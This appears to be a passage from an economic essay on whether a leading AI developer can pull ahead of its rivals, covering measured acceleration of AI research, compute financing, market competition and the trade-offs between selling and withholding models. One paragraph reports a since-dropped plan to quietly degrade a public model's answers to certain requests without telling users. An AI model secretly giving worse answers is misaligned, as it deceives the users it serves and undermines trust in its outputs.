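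The rise is steep, even allowing for Claude grading its own work. But the figure is a share of tasks, and the tasks people still do may be the ones that limit the pace of research. Anthropic tested one of these, choosing what to try next. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Mythos Preview for a next step. A second copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a poor choice, but they are still far from replacing good judgement.

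### The first measurement of speed

METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

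*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

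This is stronger evidence than a count of code or a staff survey because it concerns the finished models. It surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders still can't check most of the case, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

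If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much more. Because training compute also drives progress, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and compute matter about equally for software research, the gain in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

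Cotra and Redwood Research use nearly the same formula, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. If chips are a tighter constraint than they assume, a doubling requires an even larger gain in labour.

A doubled pace doesn't mean that r is above 1, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research. Until then, progress can speed up just because AI is taking over more of the tasks, and that source of acceleration ends once AI does them all. Researchers inside a project could therefore see the same doubled pace in 2026 whether progress later fizzles or explodes. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

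### Who else gets the speed-up?

A project that doubles its research pace gains on its rivals only if they speed up by less. If the leader is six months ahead and then works at twice its old pace for two years, the size of its lead at the end depends on how much of the speed-up spreads to its rivals.

| What the rival gets | Capability gap after two years, in years of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to close it |
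|---|---|---|
| None of the speed-up | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Half of it | 1.5 | 1 year |
| All of it, six months late | 1 | 6 months |
| All of it, at once | 0.5 | 3 months |

*The last column assumes that the rival keeps its own pace and aims for the level the leader has reached by then.*

The third row shows the earlier case, in which the rival follows the same path six months behind the leader. The lead grows beyond six months only if the rival gets the speed-up more than six months after the leader does, or never gets all of it.

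Anthropic's rivals are clearly getting some of this speed-up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI adds that overall progress probably isn't rising as fast as such figures, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. Its median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which any serious competitor could afford.

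However, the leading companies have unreleased models that are stronger than anything they sell, and Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration shows clearly only when the data include those models. Anthropic's researchers gave their fourfold estimate for a model that the public couldn't use. Methods can be private too. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that part of its speed-up comes from know-how its rivals lack and could use.

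METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So the drop doesn't measure this private part or show that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals.

The part of the speedup that the leader keeps to itself could also change as AI automates more of the research. Today a better model saves time for a limited number of skilled people. Anthropic expects that if AI does all of the research, the pace will depend on computing power and how efficiently a project uses it. A rival with slightly worse models and twice as many chips might then move faster than the leader. So far, METR has measured only one company's acceleration. Whether that company is pulling away depends on how much its rivals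 sped up over the same months and how long it keeps its best models and methods from them.

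## Does a commercial lead pay for a bigger lead?

A project with a better model can earn money for chips by selling access to the model. That revenue also pays for more researchers, and the added computing power and staff should make the next model better and bring in more customers. Fast growth also attracts investors and lenders, so the project can spend more than it has earned so far.

Whether this loop widens a lead depends on the combined effect of its steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model 10% better than its rival brings in 30% more revenue, which buys 30% more computing power. The lead grows every round if that extra computing power makes the next model 15% better than the rival's, but halves every round if it makes the next model only 5% better, even though the leader always outspends the rival. The lead also shrinks if customers barely care about a 10% difference, or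 if the rival can pay for its chips with someone else's money.

### How sales become computing power

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

AI companies fund much of their growth with money they expect to repay from future sales. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion of it is for AI chips designed by Google. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the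 chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres under similar arrangements.

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. The largest part of that debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%. Some of the 2.75-point gap may exist because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment, so the promise reduces interest on the $24 billion by at most $660 million a year.

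So a young company with fast-growing sales can borrow huge sums, but it needs richer companies to back it. One of them is Google, which guarantees part of the data-centre rent and also sells competing models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Part of what Anthropic's customers pay therefore goes to one of its main rivals, which can spend it on its own next model.

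Selling shares gives the leader even less of an edge. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, while Anthropic hoped to go public at $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). To raise $50 billion at those prices, OpenAI would have to sell 4% of itself and Anthropic about 3.6%, a small difference given Anthropic's much higher revenue.

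### What keeps customers, and what lets them leave

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets also began with a first mover, followed by many entrants and years of heavy losses. Most companies dropped out, and the one or few that survived earned monopoly profits. Fierce competition today is therefore weak evidence that AI will stay competitive.

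Fixed costs push towards the same outcome in AI. A company has to train a model before it can sell anything, but can then use that model to serve millions of customers in many industries. If training costs $5 billion, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends a tenth of it on training, while one with $10 billion spends half. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. Korinek and Vipra think this helps explain why several smaller developers gave up their independence in 2024. Microsoft, for instance, hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

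But the market is growing too. Korinek and Vipra couldn't say whether it would grow faster than the costs, though so far it has. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and, according to Epoch AI, grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. If this continues, the market could support more large developers.

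Other features of digital platforms are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful when your friends join it, but ChatGPT users gain little directly from one another. User data can help improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra say it isn't the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can even favour the follower if each extra batch helps much less than the last.

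Habit helps the leader, since many people keep using the product they know. Anthropic's business customers have stayed. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold, so perhaps three quarters of it came from customers the company had a year earlier.

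However, that doesn't show customers would find it hard to leave. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text its models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A company that pays by use can move some of its work to another model at any time, although it may have to adapt and test its software first. About 250 customers had each brought Anthropic over $10 million in the past year, and buyers of that size can ask for discounts and afford to test alternatives.

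Price competition has been strong. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% less than 20 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At the new price, OpenAI has to sell 12.5 times as much output to earn the same revenue. They describe the market as close to Bertrand competition, an economic model in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of serving one more customer. In such a market, the company with the most customers can still have little money left for research.

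Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts also affected the leader, Anthropic, reducing its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. That is noticeable but doesn't look like a price war that would stop the loop.

Rivals with rich parent companies may matter more, because they don't need to earn the money from AI first. Google can pay for AI research with its advertising income. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three top-ranked models 17 months later. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the biggest technology companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, about six times what Anthropic and OpenAI together would earn in a year at or slightly above their third-quarter pace. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that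 investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the second half of 2026. To invest more than that cash, they too have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares.

### Does the leader have more reason to invest?

A commercial lead gives a company more money to spend on research. Economists have also asked whether the lead gives the company more reason to spend that money, and their answers depend on what the leader would gain or lose.

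*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) gives a reason why monopolies last. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new patent would let another company enter its market. If the newcomer gets the patent, price competition leaves each company with $40 million a year. The newcomer will therefore pay up to $40 million a year for the patent, while the monopolist will pay up to $60 million, the amount it would otherwise lose. The monopolist outbids the newcomer, and may do so even if it never uses the patent.

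The decisive condition is that one monopolist earns more than two competitors put together:

monopoly profit > incumbent's profit after entry + entrant's profit.

This is usually true, because competitors drive down each other's prices. But the argument also assumes that the highest bidder is certain to get the patent.

Jennifer Reinganum dropped that assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, spending more on research makes an early breakthrough more likely, but nobody knows when it will come or who will make it. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 million a year, and the breakthrough would give the winner the whole market, worth $150 million a year. A challenger would gain $150 million a year by winning, but the incumbent would gain only $50 million, because most of its new profits would replace existing ones. The incumbent still has a reason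 to avoid losing to the challenger, but spending more would probably end its current profits sooner. It therefore invests less than the challenger and is more likely than not to lose its position.

Reinganum's result holds only if the breakthrough is large enough that the winner takes most or all of the market. If the old product would still sell alongside the new one, the incumbent's wish to keep competitors out can again be the stronger incentive. In Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk-drive makers, companies somewhat behind the leader innovated the most, which gives some support to the idea that followers try harder.

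Neither model fits AI very well. No company has had a monopoly to protect, and nobody can buy exclusive rights to the next good AI model, since several companies can train one at the same time. Chips and electricity are closer to Gilbert and Newbery's patent, because a company that signs a contract for them keeps them from everyone else. But keeping one rival out is worth less when there are several strong ones, because the others benefit too. If Anthropic outbids OpenAI for a data centre, for example, Google benefits without paying anything.

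Reinganum's effect is probably weak for now as well. Anthropic earned twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so holding back would have protected far fewer sales than it could win. The effect could be stronger at Google, whose AI products may take business from its own search engine, and at every company once the market stops growing so fast.

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a contest in which two companies keep investing and the gap between them can widen or narrow many times. They found that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the companies' combined profits. Suppose two equal companies compete so hard that they earn $10 million each, while a clear leader would earn $70 million and its follower $5 million. One company would gain $60 million by pulling ahead, but the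 other would save only $5 million by preventing this. The company that is slightly ahead therefore tries harder, and the gap tends to grow, though luck and the cost of the effort can change the outcome.

If the AI market is close to Bertrand competition, it meets this condition. Companies with equally good models earn almost nothing above cost, while a company with a clearly better model can charge more, which gives the leader a strong reason to stay ahead.

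In *Investment and Market Dominance* (2001), Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler examined a different advantage, the leader's larger sales. An improvement that saves one cent per task is worth $10 million to a company that sells a billion tasks and $4 million to one that sells 400 million. The larger company has more reason to pay for the improvement, and doing so wins it more of the market, which leaves the smaller company with even less reason to invest. The lead then grows, unless the follower can make the same improvement much more cheaply. Whether the lead grows therefore depends largely on how easily a follower can catch up, and in AI a follower can often learn from what the leader has already done.

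Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in research, in which a company's best internal model speeds up work on the next one. They think that in the extreme case, where AI improves itself without human help, the loop could produce a large monopoly. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to share research results and give outsiders quick access to the best models, as far as safety allows.

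### First place changed hands

In 2023 the loop seemed to favour OpenAI. GPT-4 was clearly the best model, and by the end of the year OpenAI's models had about 69% of the generative AI market. OpenAI sold 39% itself, and Microsoft, its main investor, sold the other 30%. Google had 7%.

OpenAI's technical lead didn't last. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. Anthropic briefly took first place on a popular ranking in March 2024, and Google took it in August, before OpenAI regained it with an update. The ranking is based on users' choices between two models' answers rather than a fixed test, and OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's only about 55% of the time.

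OpenAI kept its commercial lead for longer, though Anthropic later overtook it. Korinek and Vipra still described OpenAI as well ahead in users and sales in late 2024, which suggests that being first brought it customers who didn't leave as soon as another model was slightly better.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 15% |
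| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | 62% |

*Approximate annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year), from Epoch AI's figures.*

Epoch AI had projected that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's in August 2026, at $43 billion. It fitted a simple exponential trend to each company's revenue, with Anthropic's growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Both companies expected to grow more slowly than that. Anthropic had passed OpenAI by June, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

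Comparing their reported revenue makes Anthropic look bigger than it should, because when customers buy through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $17 billion and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. On OpenAI's method, Anthropic would still be ahead unless its cloud partners kept more than 41% of everything its customers paid. That would be a lot, but the amount they keep isn't public.

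At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic, a better-known product and more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Anthropic had significantly less. If a commercial lead reliably paid for a bigger one, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead in 2026. Instead, Anthropic came out ahead, because one well-chosen product mattered more than a larger budget. Its coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, seem to have become good enough around the end of 2025 for businesses to spend much more on them.

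OpenAI wasn't complacent, so this doesn't support Reinganum's model, in which challengers overtake complacent incumbents. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

OpenAI's response shows why a new leader may not pull away either. With new models, lower prices and more agents for businesses, OpenAI increased its revenue by nearly 50% in the third quarter. Anthropic grew about as fast, so its share of the two companies' revenue stayed at about 63%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's business sales doubled in three months to about half of its revenue. By that account, business sales rose by roughly $2.5 billion and consumer sales by less than $1 billion. OpenAI was therefore growing fastest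 among businesses, the customers Anthropic depends on most.

The recovery may have been short. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). So Anthropic's lead could be growing again.

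The market can be closed to most companies even when the leader changes. MediaPost reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 89% of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups in mid-2026. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two combined. Google is harder to compare because it sells much of its AI as part of search, office software and cloud services. The record up to late 2026 supports the argument that high fixed costs leave room for only a few companies, but gives much less support to the idea that the same company stays on top.

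### What one quarter implies

A forecast of dominance depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster assumes will continue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, but its quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%.

Take the contest between companies first, with OpenAI as the only rival. A year earlier Anthropic's revenue was about 0.36 times OpenAI's, and now it is 1.7 times. The ratio grew 4.7-fold in a year, which is a continuous growth gap of about 155 percentage points. To have 90% of the two companies' revenue, Anthropic needs a ratio of 9. The share formula gives

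t = ln(9/1.7) / 1.55 ≈ 1.1 years.

If one uses only the latest quarter, the growth gap is about zero and Anthropic gains nothing further. The same companies' accounts can therefore imply either that result or near-total dominance by the end of 2027, depending on the period used.

Against the rest of the world, where Anthropic's revenue starts at about 1/1,800 of total output, the range is just as wide.

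| What continues | Anthropic's growth per year | Time until its revenue equals the rest of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the second quarter | 36-fold | 2 years |
| Growth over the past year | 12-fold | 3 years |
| Growth of the third quarter | 4.6-fold | 5 years |
| The slowdown between the two quarters | Falls towards zero | Never |

*The first three rows assume that the rest of the world grows by 3% a year.*

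The last row assumes that the continuous growth rate keeps falling each quarter by the same proportion as it did between the second and third. Revenue would then level off at about $90 billion a year, only a third above its current rate. Two quarters are far too few to establish this pattern or to show that 47% growth will last. None of these rows is a sensible forecast. A company would run short of chips, power and customers long before it sold as much as the whole world produces.

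The starting share of 1/1,800 is also too high, because revenue includes what Anthropic pays its suppliers. If it rents nearly all of its computing power, about $10 billion of its $17 billion in quarterly revenue goes to them. Anthropic itself then adds at most $7 billion of value a quarter, or about 1/4,300 of world output. Starting from this smaller share, it would need a little over one extra doubling to match world output, which would add about seven months at the third quarter's pace. The correction greatly reduces the estimate of Anthropic's present size but barely changes the extrapolation, which depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

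A company also can't reinvest all of its revenue, because it has to pay for the chips that handle customers' requests before it can spend anything on the next model. Anthropic ended the quarter with an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Because it grew faster than planned, it spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing power under long contracts. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

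Anthropic's costs already include research, however, so an operating loss doesn't mean that nothing was left for it. A better test of the loop is whether the company with more revenue also spends more. In the third quarter, OpenAI had much less revenue than Anthropic but spent far more. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, Anthropic's margin was 15%, according to Nolan, which implies costs of about $14.4 billion. OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, covered by investors, on $10 billion of revenue, so it spent about $20.9 billion. The two companies may adjust their accounts differently, but the gap in spending is large.

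That can't go on forever, and a company that covers its own costs has an advantage if investors lose patience. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic stays ahead, these contracts will give it cheaper computing power than it can rent at short notice. If it loses first place, as OpenAI did, it will still owe the money after some of its customers have left.

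## Does the leader grow faster by selling its AI or by keeping it?

Some of the customers whose fees pay for a leading project's chips may be trying to overtake it. They can train their own models on its model's answers or use the model for their own research. If the project keeps the model in-house, rivals learn less from it, but the project has to pay for its chips some other way.

### An argument about trade

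Kokotajlo's 2019 essay used a toy model of projects that hoard ideas. Christiano objected in the comments that the model left out trade. He thought AI projects at the time kept their work to themselves because they didn't yet make anything of much value, and that once they had really useful technology, the projects that traded it would be "radically faster" than those that only used it in-house.

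Kokotajlo replied that a project can run for years on other people's money. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought companies with astounding technology should find investors even more easily, and added that armies routinely hoard technology. He accepted that projects that sell their AI would win in the long run, but a takeoff might not last that long.

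Christiano answered that a company lets others use its inventions because they pay, and the money funds more inventions. Until a project is a large fraction of the world, selling makes it grow faster. Kokotajlo himself then gave the strongest version of this argument, which is that if AI makes the economy grow very fast, anyone rich enough to fund the leading project today will be relatively poor in three years unless their project has been selling its technology.

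Wei Dai, another commenter, similarly doubted that even Google could invest enough in AI research without short-term profits. If growth were 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he expected at least 10% of all output to go into AI research, which would be $12 trillion a year at today's size of the world economy. But he suggested that a company could sell AI services with controls to stop customers from using them for AI research, and never hand over anything customers could copy. Google already sold its search technology without showing users the algorithm.

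Kokotajlo liked the idea and also suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and give the money to a secretive AI project. The project would use everyone's public discoveries as well as its own, and its funding would rise with the economy.

The worry about funders looks partly right so far. The billion dollars that DeepMind lost in a year would have paid for about nine days of Anthropic's computing power in the third quarter of 2026. But Google has become much richer since that loss and can still pay for a leading project.

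### How much can a seller afford to leak?

A small model shows when each side of the argument is right. Two projects start with the same technology and the same budget, and a budget of 1 produces one advance a year. The seller reinvests its revenue, so its budget grows. The keeper sells nothing and lives on a fixed budget, but it also learns a fraction ℓ of the seller's advances. If the seller has made S advances and the keeper has made K of its own, the seller is ahead as long as

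S > K + ℓS, which means ℓ < 1 − K/S.

Suppose the seller's budget doubles every year. After three years it has made 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 advances, and the keeper has made 3. If half of the seller's advances leak to the keeper, the keeper has 6.5 and is still behind. It moves ahead if more than about 57% leak.

| Time | Seller's budget doubles yearly | Seller's budget triples yearly | Triples yearly, but the keeper has four times the seller's starting budget |
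|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0% | Keeper ahead even without leaks |
| 2 years | 33% | 50% | Keeper ahead even without leaks |
| 3 years | 57% | 77% | 8% |
| 4 years | 73% | 90% | 60% |
| 5 years | 84% | 96% | 83% |

*Leak rate above which the keeper is ahead.*

The last column assumes that the project keeping its AI to itself has rich investors. For the first two years that project is ahead however many of the seller's discoveries leak to it, as Kokotajlo argued. By the fifth year it must learn more than 83% of what the seller discovers to stay ahead, so Christiano is right that the seller ends up ahead, unless rivals copy nearly everything.

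The leading companies' revenue has been at least tripling, but three times the money may not buy three times the research. If it buys only twice as much, the "doubles" column is the better guide. On the other hand, the model assumes that rivals can copy leaked advances instantly and for free. Copying takes time and money, so a real seller could tolerate somewhat more leakage than the model suggests.

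Kokotajlo's government project does better than a project that keeps its AI but has a fixed budget. If taxes always give the government project 30% of what the seller spends, its ranking against the seller reverses at a leak rate of 70%, however long the contest lasts. Secrecy is therefore easier for a country to sustain than for a company.

### The price of waiting

Serving customers also uses chips that could be used for research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Competitive advantage was the most common reason, mentioned in 12 interviews, and limited computing power came up in 10. One researcher guessed that $100,000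 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

That ratio alone doesn't settle the matter. If a customer pays $200,000 for the use of those chips, the company can buy twice as much computing power for research later. It is choosing between some research now and more later, and keeping the chips makes most sense when it can't buy extra ones quickly. Anthropic was short of computing power in June 2026 when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its best model on general sale. The Decoder reported that subscribers would have to pay for the model with usage credits after the first two weeks, until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in ordinary plans.

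Financial pressure to sell also came up in ten of the interviews. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. By this account a company needs customers to attract investors, whereas Kokotajlo had treated investors as a substitute for customers. Secrecy can also make it harder to attract investment. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists being known as the leader among the things that attract talent and investment, and a project that hides its best work gives up some of that recognition.

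*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly AI models lose market share on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from other companies. A company that holds a new model back for three months might therefore lose about half the market share it could have had.

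The loss is smaller in dollars. OpenRouter's market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, while big companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly. Still, a delay is expensive for a company that has just paid for a huge training run. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recoup a significant part of their training costs in the few months after release, before competition squeezes their margins.

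### Making money without selling the model

A company could also use its model to earn money directly. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* proposes this for financial trading and drug discovery. In trading, an advantage is worth most to someone who has it alone. If one firm could earn $100 million from an advantage, two firms that share it might earn only $50 million between them. An AI company that sold its model to trading firms would destroy part of the value and hand much of the rest to its customers.

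The essay puts the whole trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, only about three times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Even an AI company that somehow took over all of trading would get just one more year of tripling revenue from it, and would then need another industry. It would also have to learn each industry's business. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that the companies know far less than their customers about every field except AI, which gives them a strong reason to trade with those customers.

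Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, but that one with a narrow lead may do better to keep the model and sell software built with it that competitors can't yet match. Anthropic's coding and design tools already partly follow this second approach. The article acknowledges that withholding the best models would probably destroy the revenue from selling access to them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea.

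Customers have reason to worry even if AI companies keep selling access to their models. Brookings warns that businesses building applications on another company's model could lose access to it if they threaten that company's own plans.

### What if a rival hires the leader's model?

Selling becomes riskier when the product can do AI research. The economist Parker Whitfill gave an example in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If OpenAI sold access to GPT-8, a rival could use it to train its own GPT-9. The rival would then be ahead despite having spent much less, because OpenAI paid to develop the earlier models. Whitfill doubted that OpenAI could stop this by legal or technical means.

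However, OpenAI would have GPT-8 before the rival did. The rival could reach GPT-9 before OpenAI only if it had more chips or better ideas, or if OpenAI ran out of money. The rival would be renting AI researchers but wouldn't have the code and data behind GPT-8, though good enough researchers might work out the missing methods.

Even if the rival never gets ahead, it can take away most of the leader's advantage. Faster research widens a lead only if rivals speed up by less, and a leader that sells its best research model immediately speeds up its rivals too.

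People who replied to Whitfill suggested that companies would use their strongest models internally and release weaker or narrower ones. Companies could also limit how much outsiders use a model, which should work fairly well because a large team of AI researchers needs a huge number of chips, and the leader decides who can use the ones that run its model. A ban on competing use is harder to enforce, since a rival's request to fix a training program can look much like a student's. None of these measures helps once a rival has the model itself, for instance by stealing it.

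### What the leading companies have done

In 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, reported that it would stay unreleased for months, and that such gaps were becoming more common. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning that its models write out before they answer, so that competitors couldn't train on it.

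Meta also became less open. It let people download its Llama models through 2025, but *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the company offered Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own applications and paid access.

By April 2026 Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, while Anthropic offered it only to certain customers. In June the company released a slightly stronger model, as Mythos 5 to vetted partners and as Fable 5 to anyone who wanted to buy it. Fable 5 has filters that detect certain requests, including attempts at distillation (training another model on its outputs) and work on frontier AI development.

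The filters were close to what Dai had proposed seven years earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and that the filters would enforce this ban. The filters target work such as building systems that train very large models, and they either block such requests or pass them to an older model. Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5's answers to these requests worse without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that this would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, and that Anthropic made the restriction visible after criticism. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the original plan "appalling".

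Anthropic's stated reason was that it didn't want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But a filter that slows down careless developers also slows down competitors, whatever the motive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to accelerate their own work.

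Limits on a model's release sometimes come from the government rather than the company. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners.

The gap between internal and public models remained after that. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model that appeared stronger than Mythos 5, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions that it doesn't mean to sell. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and promised it to paying users within days, though Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported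 that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Within a week, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a still stronger model, which had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

So the leading companies mostly sell their AI, but keep their newest models to themselves for a while. The public could buy a model as good as Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic's staff were known to be using Mythos Preview. By November, the restricted and public versions differed little outside the sensitive fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted model scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%.

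Withholding a model also does little to protect a lead if someone else sells one nearly as good. On one of the coding tests that Anthropic reports, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. If Anthropic refused to sell Fable 5.2 to a competitor, it would lose a customer, and the competitor could still use a model that scores only about six points lower on that test. The refusal would matter much more if Anthropic's best model were years ahead of anything else on sale.

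## How quickly do rivals catch up by copying?

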